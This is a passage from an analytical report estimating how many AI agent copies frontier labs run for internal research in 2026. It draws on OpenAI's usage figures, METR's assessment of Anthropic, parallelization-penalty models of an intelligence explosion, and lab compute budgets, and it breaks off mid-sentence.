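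There may instead be a surplus of agents, because revenue may not grow enough to pay for the compute. Stewart gives annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Li and Bye expect the leading developers to reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if revenue keeps growing fivefold each year. At current API prices, that would pay for only 4–8% of the compute in their estimate. They therefore leave open whether demand will justify the hardware or there will be a glut of agents. A reader commenting on their article objects that prices have been falling quickly and won't stay at current levels. At lower prices, the same spending would buy many more agent-hours, and agents would probably be put to new uses.

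A research copy would cost a lab far more during a shortage than during a glut. In a shortage, each copy of a model like Claude Fable 5 takes up hardware that could earn about $50 an hour from customers, or $440,000 over a year of continuous running. In a glut, a copy would cost little more than its electricity, since it would run on chips the lab had already paid for and would otherwise leave idle.

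## What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about internal use in 2026

The estimates above are of how many copies a lab could run. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much their own staff use AI. OpenAI's figures imply about two copies running around the clock for each researcher, or probably a few thousand in total, which is far fewer than any of the projections. Anthropic published measures of how much research its model Claude does and let METR study how quickly its models are improving, but these results are harder to convert into a number of copies.

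### How OpenAI measured its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) came out in September, with figures up to mid-August. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on November 18, with figures for October. OpenAI values the tokens that researchers' coding agents use in dollars, at its list prices for API access. It also measures the agents' running time in agent workdays of eight hours. In the September post, "researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and the figures cover most use of coding agents.

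In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily usage, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
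| Heavy users' daily usage, at list prices | over $7,000 (90th percentile) | up to $23,000 |
| Agent workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |

Counting only coding agents misses very little of what the staff do with models. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* puts the share of Codex, the company's coding agent, at 99.8% of the output tokens generated within OpenAI each week. (That total presumably leaves out rollouts and synthetic data, which would otherwise be a large part of it.)

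In Epoch AI's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (2026), Edelman and Emberson fitted growth curves whose slope could change at particular dates and found that the dollar value of researchers' usage had recently been doubling about once a month. Epoch AI published this in early October, before OpenAI released its figures for that month. The rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits the trend well.

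Runtime grew much less, by a factor of 1.8 over the same two months. So most of the growth in dollars probably came from each agent-hour costing more, and less of it from additional copies. Researchers may have switched to more expensive models, paid for faster output or given their agents longer contexts. The median researcher may also have been catching up with the heaviest users, which would raise the median more than average runtime.

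### From dollars to copies

If an agent-hour costs $10, the median researcher's $2,400 a day buys 240 agent-hours, enough to run ten copies 24 hours a day. A research organization of 1,000 such people would keep 10,000 copies running and spend $600 million over 250 working days.

The $10 is only an illustration, and published costs range from below it to well above it. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes the spending of Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw agent software. Running 100 agents continuously for 30 days on a large codebase cost between $300,000 and $1.3 million, depending on speed, or about $4 to $18 for each of the 72,000 agent-hours. Epoch AI's revenue estimates for Claude Fable 5 imply a higher price of around $50.

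| Price per agent-hour | Basis | Agent-hours for $2,400 | Copies running all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Steinberger's agents, cheapest | 600 | 25 |
| $10 | Illustration | 240 | 10 |
| $18 | Steinberger's agents, most expensive | 133 | 5.6 |
| $50 | Implied for Claude Fable 5 | 48 | 2 |

OpenAI's runtime figure makes it possible to choose between these rows. An average of 5.7 agent workdays is about 46 agent-hours, or 1.9 copies running around the clock, a fifth of what the $10 price implies. Dividing $2,400 by 46 hours gives about $53 per agent-hour, very close to the last row. The match is partly luck, since the calculation divides a median by an average and the two prices are for different companies' models. But it suggests that research agents cost several times more per hour than Steinberger's did, and that $10 an hour is too low.

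For 1,000 researchers, the better estimate is an average of 1,900 copies running at once over the full 24 hours. If all the runtime fell within the eight-hour working day, there would be 5,700 copies during the day and none at night. The daytime number is probably between 1,900 and 5,700. More than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once, so many of the copies run at the same time and then stop.

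The figure of 1,000 people is also an assumption, but it can't make the result wrong by a very large factor. Denain and colleagues put the combined staff of all the frontier labs at around 10,000 in 2025. If OpenAI's research organization had grown to 5,000 people, which seems high, its agents would amount to 9,500 copies running around the clock. Applying Dean's percentages to 2026 hardware gave about 107,000 research copies for the leading lab, so measured use is somewhere between a tenth and a fiftieth of that projection.

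### Why the bill is uncertain

The $600 million figure is calculated as if every researcher used the median amount, but the average was higher because the heaviest users used far more than the median. In August the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day, which contributes at least $700 to the average. The next 40% each used at least the median of $600, which contributes at least another $240. The average was therefore at least $940 a day, or about 1.6 times the median.

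The average could have been much higher. If usage followed a lognormal distribution, which is common when a few people account for most of the total, the same median and 90th percentile would give an average of about $3,800, more than six times the median. If the spread was similar in October, the average researcher used between $3,800 and $15,000 a day, and the annual bill for 1,000 researchers would be between $940 million and $3.8 billion.

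The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the runtime. An average of $15,000 a day for 46 agent-hours would be about $330 per agent-hour, many times any of the prices above. Perhaps the heaviest users pay for very fast output, or OpenAI counts a session and its subagents as a single agent in its runtime totals. Otherwise, the average is probably nearer the bottom of the range, where an agent-hour costs a little over $80.

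List prices, on the other hand, overstate what OpenAI spends, because they include profit. At Epoch AI's guess of a 50% gross margin, the range for 1,000 researchers falls to between $470 million and $1.9 billion. (In a shortage of chips, lost sales would bring the cost back up towards the list price.)

If OpenAI's compute spending tripled from $13 billion in 2025, it would be roughly $39 billion in 2026. The simple estimate of $600 million would be 1.5% of that. The corrected range would be 1.2–4.8%, if 1,000 researchers kept up October's usage for a whole year.

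The recent growth can't continue for long. If the $600 million bill doubled every month, it would exceed $38 billion after six months, about as much as all of OpenAI's compute spending for 2026. Either usage will grow more slowly in 2027 or the lab will move a large part of its compute from other uses to research agents.

Not all of these agents run on the lab's strongest model, and security rules can reduce its share. On August 7, early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, and OpenAI restricted the model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, reinforcement learning for Astra-class models used 59% fewer chips. Other models used 17% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures cover rollouts and training, not researchers' coding agents. If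 the same happened with agents, a restriction would lower the number of copies of the strongest model without freeing much hardware.

### What the agents get done

The number of copies matters less if most of their work fails. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without human intervention 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate for checking on training runs, while agents failed 75% of the complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

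OpenAI's September post described the method it used for an earlier set of results. An AI agent acting as a classifier estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and whether the agent doing the task succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. If those sessions failed more often than the rest, which seems likely, the published success rates are too high. In the earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention from a person.

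The increase since March is hard to interpret because researchers changed what they delegated. The Rundown AI points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain it. But people also tend to give harder work to agents they trust, so the increase could instead understate how much the models improved.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people on how much of their team they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. This allows a rough conversion from copies to human-equivalent workers. If a team of ten would give up at most four people for the agents, then six people with agents get as much done as ten without. At 5.7 agent workdays per person each day, the six run about 34 agent workdays a day, which replace the work of four people, so it takes about 8.5 agent-hours to match an hour of a colleague's work.

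On that basis, the agents of 1,000 researchers would do the work of about 670 extra people. If an agent-hour were equal to a human hour, they would do the work of 5,700. The survey is weak evidence, because respondents didn't have to give up any colleagues and some may have compared frontier agents with older agents instead of with no agents. Still, the result is close to the low end of another estimate. If each agent writes 35 tokens per second, 46 agent-hours produce about 5.7 million output tokens. At the rates Denain and colleagues took from METR's tests of GPT-5, that is as much work as 0.7 to 7 people do in a day.

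Human researchers still make most of the decisions. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of agents' output tokens in August. In January, the largest category was research and infrastructure code. Interviewees in the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. So the division of labor may already be changing.

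OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People have to assign an intern's work and check the results, which limits how many copies each person can keep busy. A system that chose its own research problems would need much less supervision, so the number of copies could rise until the lab ran short of compute.

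### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has published less about how many agents its staff run. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to The Rundown AI, an Anthropic index estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index weights each task by the time it would take a human and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Neither figure measures how many copies did the work, because one copy working for a week and a hundred working for two hours could produce the same code.

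METR had much better access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results of eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

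METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other labs do.

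According to Lorica, METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which could have produced the same effect without AI assistance. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had more influence in late 2025. If the total speedup is 1.9, AI's share alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

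That is more than the 26% figure would suggest. If Claude did 26% of the work and people spent no time on that share, the same staff could get 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much done as before. The rest of the speedup would have to come from help with tasks that people still led, from work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or from growth in Claude's share between August and October. The two measures may also not be comparable, since models don't necessarily improve in proportion to the amount of research that goes into them.

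The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it was withholding confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. Such details could easily include figures for inference compute or the number of running agents. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might remain unsure.

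Anthropic's public statement was somewhat more reassuring than its private one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

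### One researcher and dozens of agents

A few projects already use far more copies per person than the average at OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

If 50 agents ran without stopping, the project took 13,200 agent-hours. At a list price of $50 per agent-hour, that would cost $660,000, or $60,000 a day. That is 25 times what the median researcher at OpenAI used in October and much more than even the heaviest users did. If 1,000 researchers each directed a team of this size around the clock all year, the lab would be running 50,000 copies, which would cost about $22 billion at list prices. Even at half that price, the copies would take up more than a quarter of OpenAI's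 estimated compute spending for 2026.

But formal proofs are unusually easy to delegate to agents. A program checks every step, so it catches an agent's mistakes immediately and the researcher can trust a finished piece without reading it. Most AI research has no such checker. A trial training run can give a misleading result because of an unnoticed bug, and discovering the error may take days and a lot of compute. At the success rate OpenAI measured on tasks of two to four hours, a researcher whose 50 agents each returned two results a day would have to find the 54 bad results among each day's 100.

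## How many copies AI research needs

OpenAI's researchers probably had a few thousand AI copies running at a time in October 2026. Projections for research at a single lab are about a hundred times higher, but they are estimates of how many copies the lab's chips could run. The number that would be useful depends on how much each additional copy contributes to the research, and there is much less evidence about that.

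### The estimates on one scale

The published numbers are easier to compare when each is converted to concurrent copies doing research at one lab. Epoch AI's range of 33 to 171 million agents covers the whole world. If the leading lab has 15% of the world's hardware and uses 6% of its share to run research copies, it would have 0.9% of those agents doing research, or about 300,000 to 1.5 million. Dean's 300,000 to 600,000 copies for 2027 fall in the lower part of that range.

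In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one developer's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They divide OpenAI's capacity of about 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, and allow for a factor of ten either way. The 500,000 figure is the average number of tokens that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. A model doesn't necessarily get as much done in such a run as a person does in a day, so the estimate may be too high. It also assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much compute to run as today's models.

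| Estimate | What it counts | Whose hardware | Year | Copies for research at one lab | Tokens per second, each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Copies of a human-level AI | Chips that trained it | None given | 36 million | 10 |
| Davidson | Copies of GPT-4 | Chips that trained it | 2022 | 36,000 | 10 |
| Aschenbrenner | Human-equivalent workers | One lab's expected fleet | 2027 | 500,000 | 33 |
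| Amodei | "Millions of instances" | Chips that trained the model | About 2027 | 120,000 per million | About 30 |
| Dean | Concurrent copies | Leading lab | 2027 | 300,000–600,000 | 230–430 |
| Denain and colleagues | Human-equivalent workers | OpenAI's chips for running models | 2025 | 900,000 | 33 |
| Chan and colleagues | Human-equivalent researchers | OpenAI's chips for running models | 2026 | 480,000 | 33 |
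| Epoch AI | Concurrent agents | The whole world | 2027 | 300,000–1.5 million | 35 |

In every row, research copies get 6% of the lab's compute. The conversions assume that the chips that trained a model are half of the lab's compute, and that OpenAI's chips for running models are 44% of its compute. When an estimate is given in workers, the conversion starts from the total number of tokens the worker count is based on and assumes each copy runs at 33 tokens per second. The speeds for Karnofsky's copies and Epoch's agents are also assumptions.

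Six of the eight rows lie between about 100,000 and 1.5 million, but the conversion of Epoch's figure takes both its shares from Dean's forecast, so it isn't independent support for that forecast. The 6% is Dean's own guess, and the 15% is the bottom of the range Dean expected for the largest labs at the end of 2027. The 15% may also be too high. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% in 2025, an average of 7–10% each, and at 10% Epoch's range would be 200,000 to 1 million.

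Epoch's figure tests how much work the chips can do, and on that measure the two estimates match less closely. At 35 tokens per second each, 300,000 to 1.5 million agents together write 10 to 54 million tokens per second. Dean's copies are much faster and together write 69 to 258 million.

### What each extra copy adds

If a lab doubled its research staff overnight, progress would probably not double. Some of the new people would repeat work that others were already doing, and everyone would spend more time keeping track of everyone else. Growth economists usually represent this parallelization penalty with an exponent, λ:

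rate of progress = constant × (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 0.5, going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 multiplies progress by 10, not 100. At 0.7 it multiplies progress by 25, and at 0.3 by only 4. A lab that starts with 1,000 copies and wants ten times the progress needs 10,000 copies if there is no penalty (λ = 1), 27,000 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.5 and more than 2 million at 0.3. Depending on λ, almost any number of copies in the table's range could therefore be the right one for research.

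The exponent is hard to measure because progress also gets harder over time. The standard model adds a second parameter, β, for how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances:

rate of progress = constant × (number of researchers)^λ × (level of technology)^(1 − β)

Suppose AI does all the research, and better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more copies. If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, progress then keeps accelerating without new chips or people, which is called a software intelligence explosion. Most of the evidence is about r, not λ.

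Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff used a λ of 0.7. The highest λ comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which studied the history of three subfields of AI research. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, and Chan and colleagues averaged the results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 means that adding copies speeds up progress more than proportionally. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that a hundred times as many copies would make progress about 630 times as fast, which is hard to believe.

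Chan and colleagues plausibly suggest that the returns may look too high because compute grew at the same time as the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Ho and Whitfill also measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers in each subfield, which could push the result either way. The 90% intervals for r are very wide, with the lowest starting at 0.38 and the highest ending at 3.2.

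Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate a lower r of about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They reason that the compute needed to train a model of given ability fell by about two thirds a year, while research staff and experiment compute each roughly tripled. They had no data on how much labs spend on running models for research, so they assumed it was still small.

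### Fewer, faster copies

The penalty applies to copies working in parallel. Speeding up a copy avoids it, because the copy can still use each result in its next step. If everything else in research sped up too, doubling the copies' speed would double progress, while doubling their number at a λ of 0.5 would multiply progress by 1.4.

On fixed hardware, a lab has to give up copies to get speed. Dean's 4,000 inference chips of early 2027 could run 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens per second, 4,000 copies at 1,350, or the mix that Dean chose, 300,000 copies at 230. The table compares how fast research would progress if it depended only on the speed and number of copies:

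| λ | 1.76 million slow copies | 300,000 copies, Dean's mix | 4,000 fastest copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

Dean's mix beats running as many copies as possible if λ is below about 0.92, even though it produces fewer tokens. Running the fastest copies beats Dean's mix only if λ is below about 0.4. So a large penalty (a low λ) reduces the number of copies a lab should want and makes the copies it does run more valuable.

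Thinking faster doesn't make a trial training run finish sooner. Suppose slow copies spend half of a project's time waiting for results. Dean's copies think five times as fast, but they would still need 60% as much time to finish the project. At a λ of 0.5, the 1.76 million slow copies would then make about 1.4 times as much progress as Dean's 300,000. The share of research time spent waiting could matter as much to this choice as the penalty does.

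Some problems can't be divided among copies. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that parts of mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making require steps that depend on earlier steps. Extra copies can't substitute for speed on such problems. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, similarly concludes that the whole feedback loop can't produce infinite growth in a finite time unless the time for each round rapidly approaches zero. Training runs are the obvious obstacle because they can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that a lab might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training.

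### Trammell's ceiling

Even an exponent may overstate the benefit of adding researchers, because any λ above zero implies that a lab could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough of them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible and gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's output in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

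Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, which means the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. This technology or the number of researchers, whichever is scarcer, limits the amount of useful research. Anthropic's agent teams are one example, since they let a single project use more compute at once.

This is a harsher limit than the penalty. At a λ of 0.5, the 300,000th copy still adds a little. But if the available tools could coordinate only 50,000 copies, the other 250,000 would add nothing until the tools improved. (The 50,000 is invented. Trammell does not estimate the ceiling.)

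The effect of automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of automated researchers, the standard model's prediction holds. If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of researchers, a slower explosion still occurs. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

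Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. First, experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Second, a million AI researchers need a million plans that don't overlap and a way to learn from each other's results. Today's copies are also too similar. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Bohr, and that copies of Claude Fable 5 would have the same problem however clever they were.

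Other features of AI would raise the ceiling. New copies don't need years of training, because they can start with the same context and share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump when AI takes over the research. Developers may also learn to make copies more diverse than human teams. Trammell also thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work has.

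Nobody seems to have measured where the ceiling is. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of agents and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. That would separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which are mixed together in historical data. A lab could run this experiment now at modest cost, and the result would be more useful than another estimate of how many copies its chips can hold.

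### Replies from those who expect rapid acceleration

Before Trammell's report, the main argument for an explosion was about returns to research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that, based on past progress, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Trammell agrees that this evidence matters, since an r below 1 would rule out an explosion on fixed inputs. But an r above 1 is not enough to show that an explosion would happen, because the ceiling also has to rise.

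Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, largely concede the point in an article published two months after Trammell's report. They acknowledge that the standard models may fail for extremely large amounts of research labor. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, and the models imply that infinite labor would bring infinite progress in a finite time, which real constraints make impossible.

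The concession may not much affect Chan and colleagues' main prediction, which doesn't need infinite labor. They start with algorithms that double in efficiency every 4.5 months and use the averaged λ and β. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly a year and a half. During that time, the automated workforce grows about 360-fold. Trammell's ceiling would have to rise by a similar factor. That is a large increase, but the switch from human to AI research might provide some of it.

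The prediction is far more sensitive to λ. If r stays the same but λ is 0.5, the same method shows that reaching ten times the speed takes 24 doublings and more than three and a half years. The workforce would have to grow about 15-million-fold, and a ceiling on parallel work or a physical limit on algorithms would probably stop progress long before then. With a heavy penalty (a low λ), progress is therefore much less explosive than a high r alone suggests.

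The penalty may also be smaller for AI than for people. As a research field grows, it probably has to hire less able people, which may account for some of the measured penalty. Copies of a model are all equally able, but they are likely to have the same ideas, so it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, already assumes that additional copies add relatively little to progress. If the scenario's 50,000 automated coders of March 2027, working at 30 times human speed, replaced 1,000 people, a λ of 0.5 would make progress about 210 times as fast. In the scenario, progress is only four times as fast, because coding is only part of research. By September it is 50 times as fast, although the copies' total running time, adjusted for speed, has grown only 2.5 times. Most of the scenario's acceleration therefore comes from copies that are better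 at research, which Trammell also lists as a way to speed up progress without adding researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues collected parameters that allow a rough comparison between improving a model and running more copies of it. They treat one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as equivalent to multiplying the number of copies by 1.16 to 1.35. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so switching to the newer model would be equivalent to running 11 to 120 times as many copies of the older one. The underlying estimates date from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks, so they may not apply to research. Even so, a lab that chose a weaker model so that it could run five times as many copies could easily end up doing less research.

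Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. Each extra point on the index has recently made research about 9% more productive, but in their model it would have to add 15% for the feedback to sustain itself. A shortage of compute for experiments could also limit progress. Under one formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times.

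### When copies can do only part of the work

More copies can't always make up for lower quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. More copies help only with the first group.

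In this model, even unlimited copies can raise a lab's research capacity only to:

(1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1 / (1 − σ)) times what people could do alone

Here σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. The next table applies the full model to a lab with 1,000 researchers, for three shares of tasks. It converts workers into copies using the rough figure of 8.5 agent-hours per hour of a colleague's work, from OpenAI's survey.

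| AI work per researcher | Copies running all day | AI can do 26% | AI can do 50% | AI can do 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 colleagues' worth | 28,000 | 2.0× | 4.3× | 11× |
| 100 colleagues' worth | 280,000 | 2.1× | 5.5× | 68× |
| 1,000 colleagues' worth | 2.8 million | 2.2× | 5.8× | 207× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2× | 5.9× | 366× |

The 26% is the share of research that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026, though that index and Tadepalli's tasks may not measure the same thing. At that level, 28,000 copies already provide most of the possible benefit. If AI could do half of the tasks, going from 28,000 copies to 280,000 would add less than 30%. Only when AI can do nearly everything do hundreds of thousands of copies make a large difference. (These are increases in research capacity. If λ is 0.5, the speed of progress increases by only the square root, so even the 68 becomes about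 8.)

A lab has limited use for many more copies if its models can't yet choose research directions or judge results, which probably explains some of the gap between the few thousand copies at OpenAI and the hundreds of thousands in the projections. That could change quickly, because the value of extra copies rises steeply as the last tasks are automated.

Tadepalli's simulations produce a software intelligence explosion in 49% of cases. The return on efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the same chips can run, is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In 80% of the simulations, the return on efficiency is lower than the return on capability. Copies could therefore become the scarce input if models get better at new tasks faster than the compute needed to run them falls.

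### Repeated attempts, checks and human review

The counts so far are for copies working on different tasks, but a lab may want several copies to attempt the same one. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, five attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Agents failed 75% of the time at the complex inference code, so if those attempts were also independent, the same 95% chance would take eleven.

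A lab with 10,000 such tasks under way would then need 50,000 to 110,000 copies instead of 10,000. If another copy checked each attempt using half as much compute, the total would be equivalent to 75,000 to 165,000 copies. The extra copies are worth running only if the checker can recognize the good result and the attempts fail for different reasons. If every copy fails at the same 54% of tasks, five attempts succeed no more often than one. The similarity that Trammell worries about would therefore waste compute on repeated attempts as well as on parallel projects.

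Because of the parallelization penalty, having several copies attempt the same task slows progress less than proportionally. Using five copies per task leaves a lab with a fifth as many separate tasks, but at a λ of 0.5 this cuts progress by a factor of 2.2, not 5. A lab running many copies may do better to complete fewer tasks more reliably, especially where one undetected error could spoil an expensive training run.

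Human review has the opposite effect, because it limits how many copies a lab can use. Suppose each copy returns two results a day and a person needs half an hour to check each one. Someone who spent eight hours a day checking could review 16 results, the output of eight copies. A lab with 1,000 researchers could then use at most 8,000 copies, far fewer than its chips could run.

Checking somewhat fewer results wouldn't greatly increase the number of copies the same people could supervise. If 26% of the results needed no individual check, they could supervise about 11,000 copies. They could supervise 80,000 if they checked one result in ten, and 800,000 if they checked one in a hundred. A lab that wanted to use as many copies as the projections allow would therefore have to trust nearly all of their work without human review.

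## What share of a lab's compute the copies would take

Even a lab that trusted its copies completely would have to keep chips free for the experiments they proposed. The number of copies it ran would depend as much on how it divided its chips between copies and experiments as on how many chips it had. Outsiders can roughly estimate how labs split their compute between customers and research, but they know very little about how much of the research compute runs copies.

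### Customers and research

OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best-documented case. Epoch AI used press reports on investor documents, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch added the two and got $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

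Only about a tenth of that, or roughly $500 million by Epoch AI's estimate, paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The largest run was for GPT-4.5. Epoch assumed it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Values from the middle of each range give roughly $400 million, which is most of the total for final runs.

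The other $4.5 billion was about two thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending. This remainder included experiments, synthetic data, basic research and presumably whatever OpenAI spent on running models for its own staff, though Epoch AI summarizes it by saying that most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments.

Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute that year. That leaves $7 billion, or about 44%, for inference. The two numbers come from different reports, and the inference share is sensitive to the total. With the $13 billion total that Epoch used in October 2025, inference would have taken only 31%. Neither total includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch guesses that these would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute, which would raise the inference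 share from 44% to about 55%.

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for three other companies, including the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026:

| Company and period | Compute spending | R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | 56% | 44% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | 40% |
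| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $180 million | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | 95% | 5% |

R&D took more than half of the compute in every case, from 56% at OpenAI in 2025 to 95% at Z.ai.

In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the quarter's operating loss to capacity that Anthropic rented short-term. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the same quarter.

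The 2025 split can't simply be applied to these figures. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, inference for $17 billion of revenue would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the company spent on compute in total. Serving must therefore have become cheaper relative to revenue. At 30 cents per dollar, customers would have used about half of the compute, and at 45 cents, about three quarters.

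For the size of the fleets, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the chips that a lab rents or uses, whoever owns them. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

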